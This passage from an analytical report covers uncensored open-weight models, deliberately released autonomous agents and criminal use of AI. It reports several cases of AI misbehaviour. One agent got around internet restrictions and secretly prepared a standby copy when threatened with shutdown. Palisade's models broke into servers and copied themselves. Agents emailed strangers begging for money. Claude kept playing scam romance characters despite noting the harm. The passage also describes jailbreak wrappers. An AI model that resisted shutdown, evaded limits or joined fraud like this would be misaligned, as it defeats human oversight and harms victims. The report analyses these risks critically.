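Eric Hartford, who created one of the most widely used families of uncensored models, defended removing safeguards in a 2023 essay. He argued that novelists need characters who do evil things and that curiosity about something dangerous is not a crime. He also objected to a few American companies deciding what everyone else's models may output. He thinks a person's own computer should do what they want, as a toaster or a car does, and that the user is responsible for the result.

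The argument about fiction is good. Ordinary models do sometimes refuse harmless requests, and a writer who gets a lecture about violence has reason to be annoyed. The comparison with a toaster is weaker because somebody who uploads an altered model gives it to strangers, and unlike a toaster, it could help one of them plan an attack.

What people build with uncensored models gives some idea of their motives. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend them. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools and document processing 16% each, and sexual role-play and storytelling under 6%. The sample consists of people who publish software, so it probably misses most private writing.

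The classifier labelled a quarter of the applications explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It labelled the rest ambiguous. For example, a document reader built on an uncensored model might have a malicious purpose, but its developer may just want a program that doesn't stop halfway through a crime report.

PewDiePie, one of the world's most popular YouTubers, released an uncensored model called Ajax in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs* describes an assistant that searches the web and manages email and a calendar without sending the user's data to an AI company. Ajax is an altered version of a 9-billion-parameter Alibaba model. PewDiePie thinks it makes no sense to use an enormous model for basic tasks.

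He also resents the large developers. OpenAI banned him twice during the project, at least once explicitly for distillation. He replied that the companies had stolen everyone's data to build their models. He says he drew the line at harm to oneself or others. On his lawyer's advice, he describes Ajax as "not designed to provide dangerous actionable instructions".

It is unclear where that line falls in practice. PewDiePie could find out by putting Ajax through a test like Tech Against Terrorism's, which Hadley says costs about $500 to run. Publishing the model without such a test would be somewhat careless but hardly reckless, because a 9-billion-parameter model contains relatively little knowledge and many similar ones were already available. Ajax's main effect may be to introduce a very large audience to the idea of removing refusals.

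### Uncensored models for rent

People who don't want to run a model at home can rent an uncensored one. Venice.ai, which also sells access to mainstream models, commissioned an uncensored model from Hartford and charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one of its uncensored products. Hobbyists have since republished the commissioned model in 73 repositories, so commercial and amateur developers build on each other's work.

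A newer company offers a more capable model. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that customers can use an altered version of GLM-5.3, one of the best open-weight models at hacking, through a web browser. The company's co-founder says defenders need to imitate attackers to "move as fast as possible". Security teams do need this help, and some say the service is valuable. But the company has not yet introduced robust identity checks, so an attacker could presumably sign up just as easily.

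A host can at least log what its customers do and close their accounts, which nobody can do when people run a model on a home computer. With proper identity checks, renting uncensored models to security researchers could be safer than leaving them to download their own. Without checks, renting gives people with no technical skill or suitable hardware a much more capable model than they could run themselves.

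### What removing refusals doesn't add

Removing safeguards from a model that can't explain how to make a weapon doesn't give it that ability. The model may just give a wrong answer where it used to refuse. Removing safeguards also doesn't provide materials, laboratory skills or money. Hadley makes the same distinction, saying that capability sets the upper limit on the threat and guardrails determine how much of that capability the model makes available.

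Altering a model to remove its safeguards can also make it perform worse. Hadley cites research that measured this decline and says the risk is greater at frontier scale. But when Sokhansanj tested 50 unsafe prompts, 20 altered models complied 80% of the time, compared with 19% for five unaltered ones, and only about 3% of the altered models' responses were errors or nonsense. Both could be right, because Sokhansanj's test measured whether a model complied, so a plausible but wrong answer would still have counted.

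Compliance in that test did not depend on a model's size, but the potential harm does. A small model can write a convincing phishing email but is much less likely to give accurate help with a mass-casualty weapon, so most of the thousands of uncensored models probably add almost nothing to that danger.

Hobbyists alter large models too. Tech Against Terrorism found that uncensored versions of popular open-weight models appear within three days of release. According to Hadley, researchers have demonstrated targeted removal of safeguards on Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion and won't fit on any home computer, which Hadley rightly calls a logistical barrier and not a safety property. At half a byte per parameter, K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes and needs three of the eight-chip servers described earlier, which would cost about $48 an hour to rent.

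The danger hobbyists add also depends on how often the original model refused. For hacking, they may add little, since the standard versions of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro already help with most requests. They add more in areas where models usually refuse, such as explosives, where models in the pilot refused about 80% of requests.

Biology could soon be the most serious case. Anthropic thinks Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, has probably crossed its CB-1 threshold, which covers known chemical and biological weapons. If open-weight models lag as far behind in biology as they do in hacking, some may reach that level around the end of 2026. Training those models to refuse dangerous requests would then protect the public for a few days at most, until hobbyists removed the refusals.

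### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Training a model without the dangerous material would be a more durable safeguard. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They screened the training text for terms associated with biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the main training set. In a gentler version, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones, which took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

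They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models scored much lower, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated ability. When the researchers tried to teach the missing material back, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Hadley cites a May 2026 paper by Kuo, Yadav and Smith, which found that defences of that kind were still vulnerable to simple attacks.

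This is probably the most promising result on the problem so far, but it has important limits:

- The filtered models could still use dangerous information that somebody gave them in a prompt or that they found with a search tool. None of the defences tested withstood an attack that combined further training with such information.
- At the chip price assumed earlier, training a model of this size on 300 million tokens costs only about $17. An attacker would mainly need suitable text and the skill to use it, and a well-organised group might have both.
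- The models were weak. Even the unfiltered one got only about half the questions right, where guessing would get a quarter. A much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.
- Filtering would be harder for hacking, because the knowledge needed to find flaws in software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write it.

Filtering out virology also makes a model less useful to honest users such as vaccine researchers. A developer could keep an unfiltered version private and offer it to approved laboratories.

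Hadley wants developers to try removing their own models' safeguards before release and publish what happens. He says he knows of no developer that has done so for a major open-weight release. OpenAI did something very similar with its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It filtered some hazardous biology out of the training data, then retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It reported that the retrained model still fell short of o3, its closed model at the time. Other developers could run the same test, and people would learn much more about an open-weight model from the result than from its refusal rate.

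### The case for open weights

Organisations use open-weight models to save money, keep data private and avoid depending on a foreign company. Researchers can examine them in ways that closed models don't allow. Open-weight models also give countries that will never build a frontier model some control over the AI they use, and so make it harder for a few companies to dominate the technology.

Hugging Face had an urgent reason to use an open-weight model in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts that staff wanted AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant submitting real attack commands and exploit code. The leading commercial models' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead and finished in hours a job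 that would usually take days. None of the stolen passwords or other credentials in the log left its systems.

Developers of closed models could reduce this problem by approving known security teams in advance. But a team in the middle of an attack can't wait a week for approval, and sending a log full of credentials to another company would still be risky. Hugging Face advises defenders to set up a capable model on their own machines before they need it.

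The case supports open weights much better than it supports uncensored models. GLM-5.2 was Z.ai's standard release, with whatever refusals the company had given it. Hugging Face also says the experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

Critics of uncensored models often accept the case for open weights. Tech Against Terrorism (2026) says it does not want to ban open models and would rather intervene in how people evaluate and distribute them. Hadley calls open models one of the most valuable developments in the field.

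### What Hugging Face removes

Tech Against Terrorism wants public repositories to prohibit models without safeguards. Yacine Jernite, who leads work on machine learning and society at Hugging Face, told CBS News that some of the group's recommendations are incompatible with open research. He says a model that no longer refuses isn't necessarily harmful, because refusals also block useful work. He also says Hugging Face moderates continuously and regularly acts against uploads that break its content policy. Tens of thousands of repositories openly advertise uncensored models, so removing refusals evidently doesn't violate the policy in itself.

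Enforcement against harmful uses also looks weak. In June 2026, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested the models behind the most prominent image-editing applications on Hugging Face. When asked in one plain sentence, with no tricks, seven of the top nine made a clothed person in an AI-generated picture topless.

Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face. Tech Against Terrorism made its count of 29,000 later that month, so the announcement had not obviously changed what the platform allows. Nvidia will have some commercial reason to leave the platform's rules unchanged, since people who run models at home buy its graphics cards.

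Removing an original model does little once other people have copied it. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original, often on other accounts and sometimes on other sites. But three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so acting against a few large distributors would affect far more of the supply than pursuing individual hobbyists. Hugging Face no longer hosts one of those three accounts or its models, though 10a Labs doesn't say why.

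Banning altered models from the main platform would not stop a skilled person, who could alter a model privately or get one elsewhere. It would affect casual users more. Altered models have been downloaded tens of millions of times but have only about a thousand known producers, so most users evidently rely on somebody else's work. A sensible compromise would be to leave small uncensored models alone and restrict altered versions of any model that raised concern in a dangerous-capability test.

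### How careful are the hobbyists?

Most hobbyists who publish uncensored models probably mean no harm. Their usual fault is carelessness in publishing a model for anyone to use without finding out what it can do. A person who sees evidence that a model gives accurate help with weapons and uploads the altered version anyway is reckless. Little deters such people, since many use pseudonyms and have no company or reputation to lose.

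Persuading hobbyists to be more careful would not help much. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers of uncensored models. If each independently had only a 1% chance of removing the safeguards from a particular dangerous model, the chance that none would do so is about 1 in 40,000. This is the unilateralist's curse in a very large group, so a developer who publishes weights should assume that an uncensored version will exist within days. Much of the responsibility therefore belongs to the developer, who can still decide not to publish.

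Hobbyists seem to add only a little to the risk of a catastrophe for now, but that could change quickly as open-weight models improve. This assessment would understate the risk if investigators traced a serious attack to an uncensored model that answered requests its standard version refused, and its answers went well beyond what a search engine would have found. If a highly capable open-weight model stayed on public sites for a year and nobody managed to get dangerous help from an altered copy, the assessment would overstate the risk.

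## People who release autonomous agents on purpose

A hobbyist who publishes an uncensored model leaves strangers to decide what to do with it. Other people set a model running on the open internet as an autonomous agent and wait to see what happens. Unlike the companies whose agents got out of tests, they do this deliberately. They do at least one of three things:

- They give the agent a destructive goal. Somebody who means it is malicious, though it may also be a joke or a stunt.
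- They give the agent money and make its survival depend on earning more. The goal sounds harmless, but spam and fraud can serve it as well as honest work can.
- They run the agent without supervision. Its task may be as ordinary as sorting email, but nobody is watching when it goes wrong.

### From ChaosGPT to Automaton

In April 2023 an anonymous person told an agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, dominate the world and become immortal. The agent ran on Auto-GPT, free software that let OpenAI's models work through a task in steps, and could search the web, start other agents and post on Twitter. It looked up nuclear weapons, posted about the largest one ever tested and tried to recruit another agent, which refused. The model could do almost nothing to achieve its goals, and Twitter soon suspended the account.

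Truth Terminal, from 2024, had a much vaguer purpose. Andy Ayrey, an artist in New Zealand, trained one of Meta's open-weight models on strange conversations between chatbots and let it post on Twitter. Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin. That October a stranger created a cryptocurrency token based on its jokes, Truth Terminal promoted the token, and the token's total value on paper soon reached hundreds of millions of dollars. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats Truth Terminal as an early, partial example of an agent that supports itself. But Ayrey reviewed its posts and looked after its money, so it was less independent than its reputation suggests.

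OpenClaw, which became popular in January 2026, is free software that connects a model of the user's choice to the user's own files, email and messages. Users set the agent's goals, and many leave it running unattended. Some of these agents joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they posted philosophy and manifestos and launched tokens. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents and that a person could easily post while posing as an agent, so the manifestos are poor evidence of what agents do when left alone. Wiz's findings conflict with Spivack's account in *The Quiet Part Out Loud*, which says that an agent built the site autonomously and that people could only watch.

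Unsupervised agents can also lose their owners' money. In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde, built by an OpenAI employee, had $50,000 and instructions to turn it into $1 million. According to 24.KG's *Пользователь соцсетей попросил деньги у нейросети и получил $250 тысяч*, a stranger asked it for about $320 to treat a sick relative. The agent mistakenly sent 50 million of its tokens, then worth about $250,000, instead of 50,000.

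In the same month, Sigil Wen announced Automaton, which he called the first AI to earn its existence, improve itself and replicate without a human. According to Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*, the agent starts with a cryptocurrency wallet and pays for its own servers and computing. It can build websites and sell services, and if it makes enough profit, it can pay for a copy of itself that has its own wallet. If the wallet is empty, the agent stops. Vitalik Buterin objected sharply that such an experiment might give an AI something like a survival instinct. The Pplware article describes what Automaton is supposed to do but includes no financial accounts, so it doesn't show whether any Automaton has made a profit.

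### Begging by email

The startup iLands applies a similar rule to a large population of agents. Agents pay for everything they do in tokens, and 1,000 tokens represent about $1 of computing, according to a September statement by its founder, Kaixin Tang, reproduced in Smith (2026). A new agent gets 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and can earn more by making pictures, building websites or taking on jobs. An agent with no tokens goes into "Deep Rest", from which it can recover. By early October the company counted over 89,000 agents, according to Dagens PS, a Swedish business site.

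Many of these agents emailed strangers for work. Futurism received more than a dozen such emails in six weeks, according to *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026). One agent, Yun, had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 and described looking for work as "a survival mechanic for me". Its profile picture appeared to show a child. Another, Wren, offered a Long Island newspaper a 700-word article for $75. On 29 September it had earned nothing and had enough tokens for five more days. The summary of *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) calls the agents' tasks "completely useless".

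According to the Russian site iXBT, Tang apologised and said the company had found no sign that the platform or any person had directed the emails. iLands also added an unsubscribe button. His denial may well be true, but it doesn't excuse much, because anyone who gives tens of thousands of agents an email account and a shrinking budget should expect some of them to beg. Failing to expect it was careless. Leaving the rule in place now that the result is known is closer to reckless, though the harm is small.

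### The owner who hadn't died

On 22 November 2026 an open-source developer who calls himself Vechen described an experiment in which he put Gemini 4 Neon, a Google model, on an isolated virtual computer with a letter telling it that its owner had died. Soha's *Chủ nhân giả vờ qua đời, Gemini AI tự mở ví* gives the fullest account. The agent found that the owner's bank card no longer worked, that a subscription would end in 10 days and that it might lose its server in 29. It made backups elsewhere, opened a cryptocurrency wallet and started more than 40 subordinate agents. These entered online contests for AI-made work, two of which paid $3 each.

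Vechen says that he then tried to restrict the agent's internet access, but that it got around the restriction and ran for another 13 hours. Later, when a stranger sent a message threatening to cut the power, the agent prepared a standby copy on a remote server without telling him.

Vechen is the only source for all of this, and the agent had more encouragement than "no instructions" implies. OhmyNews reports that he also told it that it needed nobody's permission, and ran it on software he had designed to let agents schedule their own work and rewrite their own code. A model in that position might reasonably infer that he wanted it to carry on. Even so, he says Claude Fable 5.2 and two versions of GPT-6.2 declined to continue independently in the same situation. If that is right, the choice of model matters a great deal.

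| Agent | Who could stop it | Independent confirmation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChaosGPT | Its creator, OpenAI, Twitter | Public posts, but the creator filmed the rest |
| Truth Terminal | Ayrey, Twitter | Good for the money, which moved on a public ledger, but weak for its independence |
| OpenClaw agents | Each owner, and the supplier of the model | Good for the software, poor for the behaviour on Moltbook |
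| Automaton | Whoever supplies its servers and model | None for any profits |
| iLands agents | iLands | Several recipients published the emails, but the number of agents is the company's own |
| The "owner has died" agent | Vechen, Google, the server companies | Press reports repeat his account |

### Motives, and reasons for feeling careful

Curiosity at least partly explains most of these cases, and few of the creators seem to have minded the resulting publicity. Truth Terminal was also an art project. Tang says he wants agents to have "a real shot at developing and creating on their own".

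People also release agents to make money, and they can profit from claiming that an agent is independent whether or not it is. Researchers at IC3, an academic group that studies cryptocurrencies, surveyed more than 1,900 projects that link AI agents with tokens. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* reports that most platforms showed no clear evidence that their agents traded autonomously. Token holders lost $191.7 million altogether, while the top 1% took 81.4% of the gains. Reports of sovereign AI deserve little trust when they come from people selling a token tied to an "unstoppable" agent, because those sellers have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

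The most worrying motive is a belief in independence for AI. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, has met people, some of them "quite well-resourced", who told him they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. Some see it as performance art. Others are certain that computation can never be unsafe because it is only mathematics. Ball names nobody, and the people he met may never carry out their plans. But his account is direct evidence of intent, which is rare for the actors in this comparison.

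Many of these people could sincerely say they had been careful. Vechen used an isolated virtual machine, Automaton stops when it runs out of money, and iLands can switch off any agent it hosts. Anyone who uses a leading company's model can also rely on that company's safeguards. These are real precautions, but each depends on the agent staying where its creator put it or continuing to need something the creator controls. Vechen says his isolated machine had enough of a connection for the agent to copy itself elsewhere.

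### Can an agent pay its own way?

Qu and colleagues say an agent can support itself only if its expected income covers the cost of its model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. The November agent earned about $5 in 30 hours, or 17 cents an hour. If it could keep that up, it would earn $120 a month, which the table compares with the cost of running one agent continuously. The first row uses MiniMax's own figure, and the next two use rental prices from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

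| Model and hardware | Cost per hour | Cost per 30 days | Share covered by $120 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax M2.5 | $1 | $720 | 17% |
| A 27-billion-parameter model on one rented chip | $1–2 | $720–1,440 | 8–17% |
| A 122-billion-parameter model on two rented chips | $5–8 | $3,600–5,760 | 2–3% |
| A trillion-parameter model on an eight-chip server | $16 | $11,520 | 1% |

So the November agent would have needed at least six times its income to cover its costs, and probably much more, since it ran dozens of subordinates. It kept running because somebody else had already paid for its subscription and servers. Subscriptions have typically cost $20 to $200 a month, so $120 would pay for some of them. But an agent that relies on a subscription depends on the developer continuing to sell heavy use at a flat price, and the developer can stop at any time.

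The iLands agents are cheaper because they do very little. They spent an average of 230 tokens, or 23 cents, a day in September. At that rate, a new agent's allowance lasts about two to six weeks without income, and all 89,000 agents together would spend about $20,000 a day. Tang says the company covers much of the cost, which helps explain why only 173 of its 27,000 agents at the time were in Deep Rest.

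To copy itself honestly, an agent needs a surplus. If it earns $r$ an hour, costs $c$ an hour to run, and a copy needs start-up money $K$, the time it takes to fund one copy is

$$T = \frac{K}{r-c}$$

Suppose an agent costs $1 an hour to run and gives each new copy $720, enough to run for a month. An agent that earns $1.50 an hour can pay for a copy every 60 days, and one that earns $2 can do so every 30. The number of agents grows only if the average copy pays for more than one new copy before somebody shuts it down. Qu and colleagues describe this as a race in which new copies have to appear faster than people remove old ones.

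An income of $1.50 an hour seems low, and one agent reportedly came close to it. Qu and colleagues cite a man who says his agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $1.19 an hour. But a hundred copies of an agent can't all win the same contest or fill the same website with advertisements, and Ball expects competition between agents to push pay for ordinary online work down to subsistence. Qu and colleagues also cite a 2025 test in which the best agents completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects. Agents have improved a lot since then, so they can probably earn more now than that result suggests.

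Crime can pay better than writing articles, and an agent that runs on stolen computers has no computing bill. Ball thinks many self-sovereign agents would turn to crime for these reasons, whether or not their creators wanted them to.

### Tests of self-replication

RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), divides an agent's ability to copy itself onto other computers into four parts: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing them on new computers and persisting there. In 15 of the 20 task families, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed more than half of the tasks at least once in ten attempts in 2025. It struggled with identity checks, and AISI tested each skill separately rather than the whole sequence. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says several of these abilities are improving, "but only in controlled, simplified environments".

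In 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research told models to break into a server and install a working copy of an AI model on it. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, compared with 6% for Opus 4, which was released nine months earlier. Both installed an open-weight model because they can't access their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, copied itself in 33% of runs. In one demonstration, it spread to three more computers on three continents in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

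The targets were easy. Each had one simple flaw, no active defences, hardware able to run the model and a password stored where the intruder could find it. The researchers also told the model where the target was. They think finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle in the real world, since few internet servers have the necessary chips.

At a success rate of 33% per target, each copy would also need to find more than three such targets for the number of copies to grow. Success fell to between 6% and 9% when copies of a larger Qwen model attacked further targets. At those rates each copy would need about 11 to 17 targets, which is a lot of expensive, badly protected computers, but that number would drop quickly if open-weight models reached Opus 4.6's success rate.

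Other reviewers are cautious. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current models can't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent servers. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence on autonomous replication speculative and conflicting. It reviews two 2025 studies, RepliBench and one in which researchers gave a model direct access to the location where it copied itself, and finds that neither showed sustained replication under realistic conditions. Palisade's experiment fills part of that gap by adding the break-in, but it doesn't show whether copies would survive a determined effort to remove them.

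### "Unstoppable" agents

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, an IC3 survey from June 2026, introduced the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down. These agents may also control wallets and social media accounts. Somebody could release one deliberately, or an ordinary agent could escape and copy itself. The survey focuses mainly on decentralised infrastructure, where no single party can intervene. It also raises a legal problem, because financial rules apply to operators, and an agent that holds its own keys may not have one.

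Spore.fun, launched in 2024, is an early attempt to release autonomous agents on purpose. Hu and Fangting (2026) write in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that its agents hold their own wallets, issue tokens to pay their costs and breed successors. The agents run on sealed hardware that even the person who deployed them cannot inspect. Hu and Fangting call an agent "feral" if it continues after its owner has died, lost the keys or stopped caring. If a feral agent goes bankrupt, anyone can revive it later by sending it money. Qu and colleagues are less impressed by current versions because most depend on a single source of income, usually selling joke tokens.

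Ball argues that self-sovereign agents are inevitable. Customers want the abilities these agents need, such as working for long periods and managing money, and any capable agent with a long task has a reason to keep its computing power, money and copies. The unilateralist's curse also makes a deliberate release likely, since only one of the many people able to release an agent has to choose to do it. He concludes that no regulation can prevent it, and that society may even want more open-weight models for its own defence.

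Ball is probably right that somebody will try. But as he acknowledges, "inevitable" covers everything from a few agents barely supporting themselves with joke tokens to millions that nobody can remove. Rules could make a large difference to which we get. Qu and colleagues concede that control by cloud companies and platforms affects how common such agents will be, even if it can't prevent them entirely.

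None of the agents described above has been shown to be unstoppable, and most of them depend on a company's model. A wallet that nobody can close is useless to an agent if the company stops answering its requests. The issuers of the main dollar-linked tokens can also freeze them. Vechen's experiment likewise depended on companies' services. A billing problem with his Google Cloud account stopped some of the agent's backup services, and a coding tool refused to build part of its restart system without an outside means of stopping it.

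But the company first has to notice the agent, and an agent entering a chess-programming contest looks like any other customer. If it has money, it could move to a competitor's model, so cutting it off might require several companies to act together.

### When the model is open-weight

If an agent runs on an open-weight model, the model's developer can't cut it off. A company that rents out the servers still can, and so can anyone who controls the agent's payments. If the agent runs on a computer in its creator's home, only the creator and the police may be able to stop it.

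Running costs also fall. A home computer with a good gaming card uses about 0.7 kilowatts, which costs roughly 10 cents an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The November agent earned 17 cents an hour, which would have covered that if a much smaller model could have won the same prizes. So an agent that can pay to keep itself running at home may already be close, but one that can pay for copies of itself with honest earnings is much further off. At 6 cents of profit an hour, it would need more than four and a half years to buy one $2,500 card for a copy.

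*The Closing Window* (2026) cites a RAND report on how governments might respond to a far more capable open-weight agent that spread by breaking into computers. The options include shutting down the global internet and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. That RAND considered such measures suggests that nobody has a good way to recall a very capable agent once it has spread.

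On present evidence, people who release agents on purpose have caused spam, embarrassment and some financial losses. Most are careless and a few are reckless, and their agents' limited abilities have protected the public more than their precautions have. They could easily do better by capping what an agent can spend, giving someone else a way to stop it, and testing before release that the agent can be stopped that way.

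This assessment would be too mild if a released agent paid all its own bills for several months, with financial records that outsiders could check, or if one kept running after its creator and the companies involved had all tried to stop it. It would be too harsh if large numbers of open-weight agents, as capable as today's best closed ones, ran unsupervised for a year and did nothing more harmful than ask people for money.

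## Criminal groups

Unlike most people who release agents on purpose, criminal groups do harm deliberately, but usually only as much as it takes to get paid. A ransomware gang locks or steals an organisation's data and demands money to restore it or keep it secret. The gang is malicious towards its victims, but may be only careless or reckless about a wider catastrophe, which would earn it nothing. Criminals are responsible for most of the world's cyberattacks, according to AP's *Microsoft* (2025), which summarises Microsoft's annual threat report.

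### Four ways to use AI

A criminal who wants help from AI has four options:

- misuse a commercial model, through an ordinary account, a reseller or a stolen account
- run an uncensored open-weight model, of which thousands are free to download
- buy a chatbot advertised to criminals
- build a model or attack software of their own

Criminal use of commercial models is the best-documented kind, because developers can examine what people do on their servers. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them were used to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Nobody can compile similar figures for open-weight models, because a criminal who runs one on their own hardware leaves no records with its developer. Threat reports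 therefore probably exaggerate how much criminals prefer commercial models.

There is little public evidence that any criminal group has trained a capable model from scratch. Instead, criminals build software that lets an existing model carry out multi-step attacks. That has become easier because free tools written for security testers do much the same job.

### What AI did in three cases

In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming agent, for data extortion against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions (HSToday, *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*). Claude looked for weaknesses, collected passwords and broke into networks. It also helped choose what to steal, worked out ransom amounts from the victims' financial records and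 wrote the ransom notes (Security Boulevard, *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks*, 2025). The criminal set the aim and let Claude make many of the decisions. Anthropic banned the accounts.

The second case, from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), involves several people the company suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One of them automatically searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and access keys that programmers had left inside. The group used stolen credentials like these to enter companies' networks, which Claude explored, writing scripts and extracting data. One member took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software supplier, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. People chose the targets, reviewed the stolen data and handled the extortion. The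 group reached systems holding tens of millions of airline passengers' records before Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted victims and authorities.

The third case is a fraud by a Chinese app studio, which ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 characters played by Claude sent about 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 people, or roughly 94 messages per person. Users paid to keep talking. The studio hired real people for video calls, which Claude could not fake, and mixed them in at a ratio of about one to three. Its instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, so Claude almost never refused. In a few exchanges, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but still answered in character. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

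Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. Its cases support this, but it chose them as the most notable it had found, so they don't show what a typical criminal can do. It also says the methods were familiar and that people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report had also found criminals adding AI to old methods, and estimated that people used ChatGPT to check for scams up to three times as often as to run them.

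Criminal groups show signs of adopting newer methods. In *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, Larsen (2026) reports that in May 2026 Google identified a criminal group using a zero-day exploit that Google believes AI helped to develop. It was the first such case Google had seen. This kind of AI assistance falls well short of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

### The market for criminal chatbots

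WormGPT appeared in mid-2023 as a chatbot that would write malware and phishing emails on request. According to Trend Micro's *Surging Hype*, it began as a Portuguese programmer's project that was due to end that August. Criminal shops later sold three versions under the same name without explaining how they differed, and Trend Micro could not tell whether they were connected to the original. In 2025 the security firm Cato Networks found that two products called WormGPT ran on xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral.

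FraudGPT came out at about the same time and cost a few hundred dollars a month. Its advertisement gave the size of its training dataset, but the seller offered no demonstration, and TrendAI's *Back to the Hype* labelled it "possibly a scam". Rapid7 (2026) says FraudGPT has since become a basic wrapper, which is software that passes a customer's request to an ordinary commercial model and adds a jailbreak (wording designed to get around the model's refusals). Most buyers use it for routine fraud, such as fake websites and scam scripts.

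Researchers have found the same pattern in much of the market. *Malla* (2024) examined 212 malicious services and identified eight underlying models, some commercial and some uncensored.

| Product | What the seller offered | What investigators found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WormGPT, original | A chatbot without restrictions | A real project, reportedly based on an open-weight model |
| WormGPT, two later products | The same | Grok and Mixtral with new instructions |
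| FraudGPT | A specially trained model | At first possibly a scam, later resold access |
| Xanthorox | A private, self-hosted AI | Jailbroken commercial models |
| Discounted Claude from a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group | Cheap access to Claude | A different model, with software that stole the customer's passwords |

The Xanthorox finding comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. In this small sample, only the original WormGPT seems to have been more than resold access or a fraud. Fraud is easy in this market because a cheated buyer can't go to the police.

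By the end of 2025, the surviving sellers of criminal chatbots mostly offered jailbreaks of commercial models, according to Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*. SecurityBrief UK adds that many "uncensored" products disappeared quickly. Relying on commercial models makes sense because the leading companies have spent far more on them than any criminal could. But it leaves the sellers dependent on those companies, which can block the jailbreak or close the account. Criminal chatbots therefore give a skilled criminal little that an ordinary account would not. They matter more to unskilled criminals. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks the market has made crime easier for them.

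### Telling criminals from states

Threat reports often describe criminals and government hackers together, but some of the best-known AI attacks were not carried out by criminal gangs. For example, Anthropic attributed the automated campaign it disclosed in November 2025 to GTG-1002, which it described as a Chinese state-sponsored group.

Storm-0940 also belongs with the states. In October 2026 it used AI agents in an attack on ConnectWise, a company that supplies software to IT firms, and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. Microsoft uses "Storm" names for groups it is still investigating, but it describes this one as aligned with the Chinese state, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. "Aligned" doesn't specify how directly the government controls the group. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft*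 (2026) gives the group's main aim as data theft. Singh's *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (2026) reports that China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusation.

An attacker's tools no longer help much in telling criminals from states. Storm-0940 used a free testing program called ARTEX. A suspect in separate breaches of South Korean financial institutions allegedly used it too, combined with Claude Code. Criminals and states also share servers and other infrastructure, and some gangs have worked with governments such as Russia's.

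North Korea is the hardest case because its government steals for money. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025) reports that the country's hackers took roughly $2 billion in 2025, about 59% of the $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency stolen that year. Like a gang, they want money, but their government protects them from the police.

### What restrains a gang

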